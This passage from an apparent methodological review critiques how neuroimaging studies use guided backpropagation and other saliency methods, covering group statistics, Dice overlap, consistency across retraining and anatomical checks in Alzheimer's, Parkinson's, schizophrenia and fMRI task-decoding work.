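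Displaying only the brain can hide clues elsewhere in the map. To avoid this, researchers can first report how much of the map lies outside the brain. They divide the sum of absolute values outside the brain mask by the sum over the whole volume, before any thresholding, smoothing or rescaling. If the share is large, they should investigate the scalp, skull and background before interpreting any bright region in the brain.

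## Combining maps over time points and across patients

Most studies that look for markers of disease publish a group map, because one person's map is noisy and may reflect individual anatomy. In functional MRI, researchers must first reduce each person's series of maps to a single map, then combine the maps across people, for example with an average or a t-test. Three studies that did this with guided backpropagation maps used different statistics, so their group maps measure different things.

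### Reducing a time series to one map

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Decoding and mapping task states of the human brain via deep learning*, trained a network to recognise which of seven tasks a person was doing in the scanner, such as listening to a story or moving the right hand. Their data came from 1,034 healthy adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. Each input was a series of 27 volumes of 75 × 93 × 81 voxels, covering about 19 seconds. The first layer combines the 27 time points of each voxel separately into three channels. The remaining layers are 3D convolutions with skip connections, followed by two fully connected layers. On people outside the training set, the network identified the task with 93.7% accuracy, compared with about 14% for guessing.

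The guided map of such an input has 27 values for every voxel. Wang and colleagues kept the value with the largest magnitude, with its sign, so 0.3, −2.1 and 1.8 would become −2.1. They then divided each person's 3D map by its maximum.

This rule preserves a brief, strong signal that an average over time would dilute, but it also keeps extreme noise values. If a voxel's 27 values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest in absolute value has a median magnitude of about 2.2, compared with 0.7 for a single draw. One person's map can therefore look strongly active at a voxel that contains only noise. These extreme values are as likely to be negative as positive, so they cancel in an average over many people.

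Keeping the signed extreme also weakens a small but steady signal. Suppose each of the 27 values has a mean of 0.2 and the same noise. If researchers average over time, the mean across people is 1.04 times the standard deviation across people. If they keep the signed extreme, the ratio falls to about 0.49, because the extreme is negative in 28% of people.

In this network, the 27 values are far from independent. The first layer uses the same weights at every voxel, so the guided value at voxel v and time t is

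map(v, t) = w₁(t) · g₁(v) + w₂(t) · g₂(v) + w₃(t) · g₃(v)

Here w₁(t) is the weight of time point t in the first channel, including any rescaling by batch normalisation, and g₁(v) is the non-negative signal that the guided rule lets through at that channel. Every voxel's time course is thus a mixture of the same three curves. Where only one channel passes a signal, the rule always picks the time point with that channel's largest weight, regardless of brain activity at that moment.

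The sign of the result can also mislead. A channel that detects a rise in the signal might have a weight of −0.5 at an early time point and 0.45 at a late one. The rule keeps the early value, so a voxel that supports the task by becoming more active appears negative.

To make the group map, Wang and colleagues divided each voxel's mean across the test group by its standard deviation, which gives an effect size called Cohen's d. They compared this map with a map of the same effect size from a general linear model (GLM), the standard analysis of functional MRI, which relates each voxel's signal separately to the timing of the task. The two maps were similar for five of the seven tasks. For example, both highlighted the upper temporal lobe when people listened to a story. They don't list gambling or relational reasoning among the matches, and the network recognised these two tasks least well.

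In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Attention module improves both performance and interpretability* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the network reached 97.4% accuracy on the same seven tasks. Instead of guided maps, the paper shows attention masks averaged over all the people. An attention mask is part of the network and rescales its feature maps on the forward pass, so it affects the output, but it does not indicate whether a region counted for or against a particular task.

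### Averaging over a chosen time window

In *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* (2019), Thomas, Heekeren and colleagues avoided the problem of extremes. Their system, DeepLight, classifies one functional MRI volume at a time. It cuts the volume into horizontal slices, processes each slice with convolutions and combines the slices in sequence with a recurrent network. They trained it on data from 70 people to recognise whether a person was looking at body parts, faces, places or tools. It correctly classified 68.3% of the volumes from 30 other people, compared with 25% for guessing.

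They explained these decisions with LRP, using only correctly classified volumes from 5 to 15 seconds after each block of pictures began, when the blood-oxygen response should be strongest. After light smoothing, they averaged the maps within each person and then across the 30 people.

Physiology determined the time window in advance, so noise in the maps could not affect which time points were included. The LRP values of a volume add up approximately to the score being explained, so the group map estimates each voxel's average share of that score. An average of guided backpropagation maps cannot be interpreted this way. However, the group map leaves out misclassified volumes, so regions that often contributed to errors may not appear.

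DeepLight's maps also changed plausibly over time. Relevance in the brain regions known to respond to faces and places began to peak about five seconds after a block started, as the blood-oxygen response does. A method that copied fixed anatomy could not produce this pattern, but one that followed the changing signal might. For comparison, Thomas and colleagues made maps by multiplying a linear classifier's weights by the same volumes. These maps matched the expected regions less well, and the match varied much less over time. The changing signal alone therefore doesn't seem to explain DeepLight's pattern.

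### What the group statistics test

Cohen's d measures effect size but does not test a hypothesis. Studies that report significant voxels use one of the following tests.

| Test at each voxel | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One-sample t-test | The average map value over all people is zero | The values tend to have the same sign |
| Two-sample t-test | The average is the same in both groups | The two averages differ |
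| ANOVA | The average is the same in all groups | At least one group's average differs |

Rejecting any of these null hypotheses supports a conclusion only about the map values. Researchers need a separate argument to show what the network uses to make its decision.

*Deep Learning for Classifying and Cognitive Profiling of Subcortical Vascular Cognitive Impairment* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the one-sample test. The study included people with disease of the small blood vessels deep in the brain, of whom 134 had cognitive impairment and 171 did not. The network was a small DenseNet, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, with about half a million weights. It received two diffusion MRI measures for each voxel: how strongly water movement favours one direction, and how freely water moves overall. It correctly classified 90.2% of 61 held-out patients. After the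 researchers adapted it to a second group of patients using scans without diagnoses, it correctly classified 92.6% of 95 other patients from that group.

He et al. made a guided map for each of the 61 patients, ran a one-sample t-test at every voxel and corrected for the number of voxels. The significant voxels lay in 11 white-matter regions, including the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. The region with the largest weight was the corona radiata, a fan of fibres beneath the cortex. They describe the 11 regions as contributing to the model's decision, and note that small-vessel disease is known to damage them.

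The t-test can't support the first of these claims by itself. Suppose the mean guided value at a voxel is half its standard deviation. Then

t = 0.5 × √61 ≈ 3.9

which has a p-value of about 0.0002 before correction. The calculation is the same whether the voxel helps to identify impaired patients or lies on an edge that every brain has. With four times as many patients, t would double to 7.8, so larger studies will find more shared edges to be significant. The corpus callosum borders the ventricles, where water moves much more freely, so its edge should be strong in nearly every patient's scan.

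The 61 patients also included 27 diagnosed with impairment and 34 without it, so a one-sample test on all 61 can't show whether the two groups' maps differ.

The test is even less informative if researchers take absolute values first, so one-sample tests need signed maps. The absolute value of standard normal noise has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, which gives t ≈ 10 over 61 patients even when there is no signal.

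For further evidence, He and colleagues trained a second network to estimate six cognitive test scores from the diffusion measures inside the highlighted regions. The estimated scores correlated with the true scores at 0.46 to 0.75. This suggests that the tissue in those regions contains information about cognition, but the classifier may have used other tissue. Small-vessel disease affects white matter widely, so the result supports the map only if the same amount of white matter elsewhere predicts the scores less well.

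### Sorting patients by their maps

The same study used guided maps to divide impaired patients into risk groups. He and colleagues first used data from 44 impaired patients to compute six reference maps of how much information each voxel's diffusion measures gave about each cognitive test. They then used SSIM to measure how similar each impaired patient's guided map was to each reference map. For each test, K-means clustering, which groups values around common centres, sorted the patients into low, moderate and high similarity. The researchers interpreted these groups as levels of risk for the corresponding kind of impairment.

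He and colleagues report that similarity differed significantly between the clusters, with p-values as small as 2 in 100 million. They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, and their null hypothesis was that all the clusters have the same distribution of similarity. This is false by construction, because the clustering sorted patients by their similarity. The test can give a significant result even when the data are evenly spaced. For example, dividing the numbers 1 to 9 into {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} gives a p-value of about 0.03, although the numbers have no natural clusters.

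A meaningful test would compare the patients' cognitive scores between clusters. He and colleagues report that patients with higher similarity performed worse, but the p-values they give for the clusters are for similarity rather than cognitive scores. When they rebuilt the reference maps from random samples of 80% of the patients, between 0% and 32% of patients changed cluster, depending on the cognitive test, so the clusters are fairly stable. That doesn't make them valid measures of risk, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet checked them against long-term outcomes.

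The similarity scores may not depend much on the network either. If a guided map largely follows the scan, its resemblance to a reference map could simply reflect where the patient's white matter is damaged. Computing the similarity between the reference maps and the diffusion images would show whether the guided map adds anything.

### When the scans themselves differ

A comparison between groups removes edges that are equally strong and in the same place in everyone, which makes it more informative than a one-sample test. However, once the network and the class score are fixed, a saliency map depends only on the scan. If two groups of new patients have scans with the same distribution, their maps will also have the same distribution, whatever the network has learned. A real difference between the groups' maps therefore means that their scans differ, but the network may or may not use that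 difference.

The border between tissue and fluid from the earlier example of image recovery illustrates this. Suppose the ventricle extends one voxel further in patients than in healthy people. A large random network gives these guided values, apart from a constant factor:

| Voxel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, healthy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
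| Scan, patients | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided map, healthy | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.85 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Guided map, patients | 1.73 | 1.85 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −1.23 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

The scans differ at one voxel, but the maps differ at five. With enough patients, all five differences would be significant in a t-test, even though the network is random and can't diagnose anything. The five voxels would also lie beside the ventricles, where a neurologist might expect signs of dementia.

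Highlighted features can also fail to differ between groups. Rahman and colleagues describe an autism study in which the ten brain connections that an explanation method ranked highest did not differ significantly between autistic people and controls. This doesn't prove the explanation wrong, because a network can use features in combination, including suppressors. But a group map, a test on the scans and an account of the model are different things, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

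Two flaws in a study's design can create a group difference in the maps even when the scans do not differ. One is explaining a different class for each group. Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026), in *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, used a t-test at every voxel to compare Grad-CAM maps of people with schizophrenia and healthy controls. Their networks had a single output, which the researchers explained directly for patients and in reverse for controls. Reversing the output flips the sign of the weighted sum that Grad-CAM passes through its ReLU. If the sum is (2, −1, 3) in three cells, the map is (2, 0, 3) in one direction and (0, 1, 0) in the other. The two maps of a single scan do not overlap, so the groups would differ significantly even if all the brains were identical. To avoid this, researchers need to explain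 the same class score for everyone.

The other flaw is mapping patients from the training set. A network may process scans it has partly memorised differently from how it processes new ones. If one group contributed more to the training set than another, this effect can look like a difference between the groups.

### The match with activation maps

Wang and colleagues considered whether their network had used something other than the intended brain activity, such as responses to the different pictures shown in each task. They argue that the similarity between the guided maps and the GLM maps makes this unlikely. But both kinds of map come from the same functional MRI signals, so a guided map that preserves strong task-related signals from its input will resemble the GLM map whether or not the later layers use those signals.

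The resemblance still shows that the guided maps contain information about the task. The borders of the brain are much the same in all seven tasks, so a map that copied only anatomy could not have matched a different activation pattern for each task. It is less clear whether the task information comes from the input or from what the network learned.

A match with the GLM map also doesn't rule out that the network used responses to the pictures, because the GLM map includes those responses. In the right-hand task, both maps highlighted visual areas at the back of the brain as well as the motor cortex. People in that task follow visual cues, so a network could have recognised the task partly from their brain responses to the cues.

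A second experiment answers this objection better. Wang and colleagues retrained the network on data from 43 people to distinguish two memory tasks that both used pictures of bodies. People compared each picture with a fixed target in one task and with the picture shown two earlier in the other. The network was 89.0% accurate, which the type of picture can't explain. This accuracy is stronger evidence against the use of nuisance signals than any similarity between maps. The guided maps again highlighted visual areas, as did the GLM maps. Attention may have changed the activity there, or the guided maps may have shown areas that were active in both tasks but did not help distinguish them.

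There is also direct evidence that agreement with GLM maps is a poor measure of faithfulness. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, found that the more faithful methods generally agreed less well with GLM maps. Guided backpropagation was among the methods that agreed well but were less faithful. The inputs in that benchmark were themselves GLM maps of single trials, so a method that copies its input would have had an advantage. But the plain gradient also agreed well, so copying cannot be the whole explanation.

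Wang and colleagues thought the guided maps had potential for locating task-related areas, but warned that the statistical properties of guided backpropagation were still unclear.

### The Parkinson's contrasts

*Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies in neuropsychiatric subtypes* (Jiménez-Farfán, Constantine-Macias and colleagues, 2026) used T1-weighted scans to compare four groups of people with Parkinson's disease who had not yet started medication. Of the 364 people, 49 had apathy, 64 had an impulse control disorder, 23 had both and 228 had neither.

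The researchers aligned each scan to a template by only shifting and rotating it. They removed everything outside the brain and applied a Sobel filter, which replaces each voxel's intensity with a measure of how sharply intensity changes around it, so the network received images of edges. The network combined 3D convolutions with transformer layers and was 89.9% accurate in cross-validation, where each scan is classified by a network that was not trained on it.

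The researchers masked out non-brain voxels in the guided maps, shifted each map so that its most common value was zero, rescaled it and smoothed it with a filter 8 mm wide at half its height. They then used an ANOVA to compare the four groups at every voxel, adjusting for sex and intracranial volume and keeping the chance of any false positive across the brain to at most 5%. In follow-up tests, each of the three groups with symptoms differed from the group with neither, mainly in the prefrontal and temporal cortex and the left cerebellum. The three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

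The scans themselves could have produced these group differences, even if the network's training contributed nothing. A guided map that follows its input will follow the edges in these scans, so anything that strengthens or moves edges can create a group difference. Shifting and rotating the scans does not remove differences in brain shape, and the adjustment for skull volume corrects only for overall size. Scanners can also affect edge strength. Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues did not include the scanner in their statistical model, and they concede that some scanner effects may remain.

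It is puzzling that the group maps do not differ among the three symptom groups. When the researchers applied their final model to all 364 scans, it classified every patient in these groups correctly. It could therefore distinguish apathy from impulse control disorders in these patients, but the maps do not show how.

Small samples don't fully explain this. For a given effect size, the power to detect a difference between groups of n₁ and n₂ people increases with n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂). The difference between patients with both symptoms and those with neither was significant even though this value was only 21, lower than the 28 for apathy versus impulse control disorders.

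The model's familiarity with its training scans may have contributed to the differences between groups. The researchers made the maps from the full dataset, not just held-out patients. To balance the classes during training, they had kept only 20% of the samples from patients with neither symptom, 75% of those from patients with impulse control disorders and all of those from the other two groups. The final model correctly classified 83.4% of the patients with neither symptom and 100% of those in the other groups, as might happen if it had partly memorised the scans used most in training. Every significant comparison involved the group with neither symptom. This pattern doesn't prove that familiarity caused the differences, but the study doesn't rule it out.

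### How well the safeguards work

Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues knew that guided backpropagation can behave like an edge detector, so they took several precautions, including repeating the analysis with integrated gradients, using a black volume as the blank reference. The differences again involved the prefrontal, orbitofrontal and temporal cortex, but covered a smaller area. They concluded that the network did rely on these regions.

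The two methods are less independent than this conclusion requires. Integrated gradients also carries the input's structure into the map, so with a black baseline and an edge-filtered input, its values are large only at edges. Both methods could therefore pick up the same group difference in edges. They were also applied to the same network and patients, so any effect of memorised scans would appear in both sets of maps. Their agreement makes it less likely that the guided rule alone caused the result, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. The guided rule may also have applied to only part of this network, since transformer layers usually contain activation functions other than ReLUs.

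The researchers also tried smoothing filters of 4 and 6 mm. The maps looked broadly the same, so the result doesn't depend on one particular filter size.

As a further precaution, they turned the significant differences into regions of interest and measured the anatomy there in the original scans. Volume, cortical thickness and folding did not differ between the groups. They then measured 94 texture features, which describe how intensities vary between nearby voxels. Eight differed between patients with both symptoms and patients with neither. Checking the scans this way is the right approach for anyone looking for a marker.

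The statistical support for these eight features is weak. The researchers tested 94 features in each of four regions (376 in total) and first kept every feature with an uncorrected p-value of at most 0.05. If the groups did not differ, about 19 features would be expected to pass that step by chance. The researchers did correct the later comparisons between pairs of groups. The effect sizes were between 0.022 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the eight features had the same medians and spreads as each other in both groups, so they probably measured nearly the same thing. Only 23 patients had both symptoms, and the researchers call the findings exploratory.

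One of the four regions was a negative control, made up of all the brain tissue outside the highlighted areas. No texture feature differed there, which the researchers took as a sign that the differences were specific to the highlighted areas. But as they acknowledge, measurements of such a large and varied region could miss a small local difference. It would be a stronger test to use many control regions of the same size and tissue type as the highlighted ones and see how often an arbitrary region shows eight differences.

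Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues also measured texture in standard atlas areas that overlapped with the highlighted regions, rather than within the exact outline of the saliency differences. The atlas covers only the cerebral cortex, which it divides into 600 areas, so it could not be used to check the cerebellum. With atlas areas, the outline of a map no longer affects the measurement, but the maps still determined which areas to measure, and they came from the same patients. If the maps followed differences in the scans, this procedure would select areas where the scans differed and then find that they differed. The researchers acknowledge this remaining circularity and recommend a new study with regions chosen in advance.

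### Controls for a group map

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by making the group map only from held-out patients and explaining the same class score for all of them. They should not use the held-out patients to choose the network, threshold or smoothing. In a small study, cross-validation can give every patient a map from a network that was not trained on that patient. The networks differ between folds, so every fold should contain the groups in the same proportions.

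The easiest further control is to run the same statistics on the scans, replacing each guided map with the original scan and then with an edge-filtered version, while keeping the mask, smoothing, covariates and correction the same. For the small-vessel study, a one-sample test on edge-filtered diffusion images would show whether the same 11 regions appear without any network. For functional MRI, researchers should also apply the same reduction over time to each voxel's signal after subtracting its average. If the image statistics peak in the same places as the guided-map statistics, the guided maps may have added little.

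Group comparisons can also include each patient's edge strength at a voxel as a covariate in the test at that voxel. Any difference that remains is not just a linear effect of edge strength there. This only partly solves the problem, because neighbouring edges can still influence the guided map.

Maps from networks with random weights show what the architecture and the scans produce without training. Researchers can map the same patients' scans with, say, 19 random networks and compute the group difference for each network. If random and trained networks were equivalent, the trained one would have the largest difference only 1 time in 20. This test is fairly easy to pass, because training changes the filters in the early layers even if the map does not depend on the diagnosis.

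Networks trained on shuffled diagnoses are a stricter comparison. Their filters have adapted to real scans, but they have learned no link between scan and diagnosis that would apply to new patients. Researchers can use these networks to map held-out scans, then group the maps by true diagnosis. If the maps of patients and healthy people differ as much as they do with the properly trained network, the difference probably comes from the scans. Training these networks can take a long time. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, networks reached between 85.1% and 98.7% accuracy on shuffled functional MRI labels after 2,000 passes through the training data.

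This differs from the permutation tests in standard neuroimaging software, which shuffle the group labels after the maps have been made. Those tests estimate how often a difference would arise by chance, but they can't separate the effect of the scans from the effect of the network's training, because the network stays the same throughout.

Finally, the group map should be similar when researchers train the network again. Jelitzki and colleagues trained seven different architectures on the schizophrenia data. All averaged above 70% accuracy, with no significant differences between them, but their maps varied widely. The researchers rejected five of the networks, mostly because the maps highlighted too much outside the brain or varied too little between the groups. The 1% of voxels with the strongest group differences did not overlap between the remaining two networks.

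## Comparisons with other methods on 3D brain scans

Rahman and colleagues list 39 neuroimaging papers that used guided backpropagation, often as a baseline for other methods. Three detailed comparisons come from one research group at the Charité hospital in Berlin. All three used the same 969 T1-weighted scans, from 193 people with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy older people. Their networks were nearly identical, with four convolutional layers (only eight filters in the first) and two fully connected layers. Because the studies overlap so much, a finding that recurs in all three may be specific to these scans or this network design.

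### Four methods on one Alzheimer's classifier

*Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Rieke, Eitel and colleagues, 2018) compared the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and two kinds of occlusion, one blanking out a cube 40 voxels wide and the other a whole atlas region at a time. The network was 77% accurate in cross-validation. The researchers averaged the maps of 30 patients and of 30 healthy people, using absolute values for both gradient methods, and added up the values in each region. The table shows two regions' shares of the total.

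| Method | Middle temporal gyrus, patients | Inferior temporal gyrus, patients | Middle temporal gyrus, healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 6.1% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 7.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Occlusion with a cube | 12.1% | 9.2% | 6.2% |
| Brain-area occlusion | 29.7% | 14.8% | 20.4% |

In patients, all four methods ranked these two parts of the temporal lobe highest. The hippocampus was in the top four only with brain-area occlusion, at 4.1%. The methods differed much more in how concentrated the relevance was. Rieke and colleagues point out that occlusion misses evidence spread widely over the cortex, because most of it stays visible when one patch is blanked out.

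Rieke and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between the average maps, given here in units of 0.0001. For patients, the guided backpropagation map was 4.09 from the plain gradient map and 6.47 from the cube occlusion map. The brain-area occlusion map was 11.16 to 11.48 from the other three. They concluded that the two gradient methods were relatively similar. For healthy people, though, the plain gradient map was slightly closer to the cube occlusion map (4.09) than to the guided backpropagation map (4.36).

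Euclidean distance is a poor measure of whether two maps agree on location when one is much more concentrated than the other. Suppose a map has all its relevance in one of 100 voxels. Its distance is 0.995 from a map spread evenly over all 100 voxels and 1.005 from a map spread evenly over the other 99. The large distances for brain-area occlusion may therefore mostly reflect how concentrated its maps are.

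Each brain region's share of the plain gradient map was almost the same in patients as in healthy people. The choice of class could not have changed these maps, because the researchers backpropagated from class probabilities and took absolute values. With two classes, the gradients of the two probabilities differ only in sign, which taking absolute values removes.

### Which change would matter, and what contributed

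Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, compared guided backpropagation with LRP. Their network correctly classified 87.96% of 172 test scans from 60 people. They argue that guided backpropagation identifies which change to the voxels would alter the outcome most, while LRP identifies what contributed to a particular person's Alzheimer's score.

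LRP is meant to measure contribution, whereas guided backpropagation is meant to measure sensitivity, though only loosely. A contribution map should therefore be brighter when the network is nearly certain of a patient's diagnosis, and a sensitivity map should be brighter when the case is ambiguous enough that a small difference in the scan could change the diagnosis.

The average LRP maps were much brighter for patients than for healthy people. The average guided maps were similar for the two groups, and some regions, including the white matter and the cerebellum, had higher values in the healthy group. Guided maps were brightest for misclassified people, most of whom were healthy but labelled as patients by the network. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the network's output for these people was uncertain and easily changed.

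The softmax alone could produce this last result. If the backward pass started from the probability, as their description implies, a confident case would get a fainter map than an uncertain one with the same pattern.

LRP's contrast between the groups is also partly built in. The relevance in an LRP map adds up to the output it explains, and Böhle and colleagues explained the Alzheimer's output for both patients and healthy people. If that output is 0.9 for a patient and 0.1 for a healthy person, the patient's map has nine times as much total relevance. If the relevance had the same spatial pattern in both people, every region would be nine times as bright in the patient's map. The contrast therefore doesn't show that LRP found the right regions. It is more informative to compare the ratio of patients' to healthy people's relevance across regions. This ratio was highest in parts of the temporal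 lobe, including the hippocampus and the amygdala.

Böhle and colleagues then tested whether the maps followed the disease in individuals. Among correctly classified patients, LRP relevance in the hippocampus had a correlation of −0.560 with hippocampal volume, so patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. The correlation for guided backpropagation was 0.096, which was not significant. This is the study's best evidence for LRP, but differences in total relevance may again affect the result. Patients with a small hippocampus may get higher Alzheimer's outputs, which would raise their relevance everywhere. Correlating volume with the hippocampus's share of each map's total relevance would remove that effect.

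The main LRP results also used the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues proved that in deep networks, this rule's maps can become nearly independent of the class, apart from their overall brightness. This network may be too shallow for this to happen. But *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), a review, considers guided backpropagation too flawed a baseline for the comparison to support strong conclusions about LRP.

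### Agreement with known anatomy

Rieke et al. and Böhle et al. both checked their maps against the medical literature. This check can expose a bad map or a bad model, for example when the map highlights the scalp. But it is easier to pass than it sounds, because a map could match the literature by highlighting any of several areas. Böhle et al. cite research linking Alzheimer's disease to areas in the temporal, frontal and parietal lobes. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* warns that researchers will usually find some paper to support their findings, and advises them to consult established clinical references.

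Region size makes a match even easier. When researchers add up the values in each region, a map with the same value everywhere ranks the regions by volume. The middle temporal gyrus is one of the larger regions in the atlas that Rieke and colleagues used. Böhle and colleagues found that their sums largely followed region size, so they also divided each sum by the region's volume.

By that measure, both LRP and guided backpropagation ranked the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal area near the top. The optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, also ranked highly in both, although it is not an established marker of Alzheimer's disease. It is small and sits beside fluid, so strong edges or a slight misalignment with the atlas might explain its rank. Guided backpropagation also ranked several fluid spaces near the top, including the third ventricle and the part of the lateral ventricles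 next to the hippocampus, whereas the fourth ventricle was the only fluid space in LRP's top 25 regions. A reader who checked only the hippocampus would count both rankings as successes.

Anatomical judgements can also favour a method for how its maps look. Rahman and colleagues report that Dyrba and colleagues (2020) compared six methods on one 3D Alzheimer's network. Judging by eye, Dyrba and colleagues found that the guided and Grad-CAM maps were more scattered than the LRP maps and fitted earlier findings less well. But if the network relied on scattered evidence, a scattered map would be the faithful one.

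### Ten training runs of the same network

In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) trained the same network design ten times, each time from new random weights. Balanced accuracy averaged 86.74% and ranged from 83.06% to 90.12%. They averaged the maps of correctly classified patients within each run, then compared these averages between runs.

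Researchers compared pairs of runs by counting how many of the ten highest-scoring brain regions the two runs had in common. They ranked regions by total attribution, by attribution per unit of volume, and by gain, which is the total for patients divided by the total for healthy people. They also measured the distance between attribution maps after scaling each to a maximum of 1.

| Method | Shared regions, total | Shared regions, per volume | Shared regions, gain | Distance between maps |
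|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% | 2,930 |
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% | 2,241 |
| Gradient × input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% | 3,102 |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% | 25,553 |

Eitel and Ritter concluded that LRP and guided backpropagation were the most coherent methods, and called methods with similar results across runs "highly preferable".

The 96.6% is less impressive than it looks, because large regions such as the white matter and the cerebellum get high totals in every run. Ranking regions by size alone would score 100%. The gain removes the effects of region size and of whatever patients and healthy people have in common, and by this measure guided backpropagation scores 68.6%. Most of the reported averages could not come from distinct pairs of ten runs alone, so they seem to include each run's comparison with itself, which is always 100%.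 Excluding these self-comparisons lowers the 68.6% to about 65%.

The distances put occlusion at a disadvantage because its maps are blurry. Suppose a sharp map has 100 voxels at full brightness, and all of them move in the next run. The distance between the two maps is the square root of 200, or about 14. If a blurry map has 10,000 voxels at full brightness and only half of them move, the distance is 100, even though the blurry maps agree far better.

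Even with perfect measures, consistency would be ambiguous, because networks with similar accuracy may rely on different parts of the brain.

| | The networks rely on the same regions | The networks rely on different regions |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful method | Consistent maps | Inconsistent maps |
| Method that ignores the weights | Consistent maps | Consistent maps |

An edge detector applied to the scans would rank first in every column of Eitel and Ritter's comparison, with a distance of zero, because its output does not depend on the network. Preferring consistent methods makes sense only if the networks have learned the same thing.

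Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, trained a 3D network to detect Alzheimer's disease from maps of grey matter. They then searched for a mask marking the tissue that had to change before the network stopped classifying people correctly. According to *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, this masking method was robust by several criteria, but retraining the network produced different masks even though its performance stayed the same. The review concludes that retraining cannot test the robustness of a saliency method, and that the consistency of guided backpropagation maps may be a sign that they ignore the network's weights.

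Eitel and Ritter's own images are evidence against the strongest form of that reading. Some of the ten average guided backpropagation maps highlighted the hippocampus and others did not, and some assigned a large share of the attribution to the cerebellum. The maps were averaged over nearly the same scans, differing only in which patients each network classified correctly, so nearly all of this variation must come from the weights. The outer edges of the brain were bright in almost every run. Each network had only eight filters in its first layer, so the variation could reflect those filters more than any difference in what the networks used to make the diagnosis.

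Retraining also leaves the architecture unchanged. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that Grad-CAM maps of ordinary images agreed well between training runs of one architecture but only moderately between architectures. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) measured the stability of explanations for lung disease classifiers. With the architecture and training protocol fixed, changing the saliency method lowered the stability score for pneumonia from 0.774 to 0.606, but the score for lung opacity only from 0.767 to 0.725. A consistency score therefore depends on both the network and the saliency method.

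### An overlap of 0.94 in a study of sex differences

Kan and colleagues reported the closest agreement between guided backpropagation and other methods. They used scans of 507 men and 606 women aged 22 to 36 from the Human Connectome Project, shrunk to 58 × 70 × 58 voxels. Their network identified a person's sex with 92% accuracy. They compared guided backpropagation maps and Grad-CAM with Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region whose blurring changes the prediction.

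They turned each map into a mask by keeping the voxels above a threshold, and measured overlap with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both masks) / (voxels in mask A + voxels in mask B)

The score was 0.93 between guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and 0.94 for each of the other two pairs. Kan and colleagues concluded that the methods showed similar patterns and that the predictions were stable and trustworthy.

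Kan and colleagues chose thresholds to set everything outside the brain to zero. They used 0.04 for guided maps and 0.65 for the other two, explaining that guided maps have much smaller values. A threshold just high enough to remove the background may leave most of the brain in the mask, and two masks that both fill the brain will overlap even if the maps highlight different regions inside it.

If both masks cover the same fraction p of the brain and the covered voxels are random, the expected Dice score is p. If the masks overlap as little as possible, the score is 2 − 1/p, or zero when p is below one half.

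| Share of the brain in each mask | Dice, random masks | Dice, greatest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 94% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Masks covering 94% of the brain would therefore reproduce the reported result even if they never left out the same parts. Kan and colleagues do not report how large the masks were. They also found that guided maps and Grad-CAM were very sensitive to slight changes in the weights, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect agreement unless the masks mostly followed the outline of the brain.

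However, the perturbation mask the researchers used to find the most important regions was much smaller than the brain. They computed what fraction of each of 246 grey-matter regions lay inside the mask, then rescaled the fractions to add up to 1. The highest rescaled value was 0.0131. Since no original fraction can exceed 1, the original fractions added up to at most 1/0.0131, or about 76, an average of at most 31% per region. A Dice score of 0.94 would be striking for masks this small, since random ones would score about 0.31. But the Dice comparison may have used larger masks, in which case the score has no bearing on the regions the paper names.

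Reporting the size of each mask and its Dice score with the whole brain would easily settle this. A fairer comparison would keep the top 10% of brain voxels in every map, so that chance agreement is 0.10.

Kan and colleagues also multiplied the scans by the average perturbation masks and classified them again. Accuracy was 59% with the men's mask, 59% with the women's and 82% with both combined. They concluded that the combined mask contained all the necessary information, although accuracy on the intact scans was 92%. They did not run this test with the guided backpropagation maps.

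### Bright voxels outside the brain

Masking affected a larger comparison more directly. In *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) applied seven methods to a 3D network that estimates a person's age from a skull-stripped scan. Estimating age is regression, not classification, but the maps work the same way. They used scans of 13,394 adults with normal cognition, and the network's average error on 1,339 held-out people was 3.3 years.

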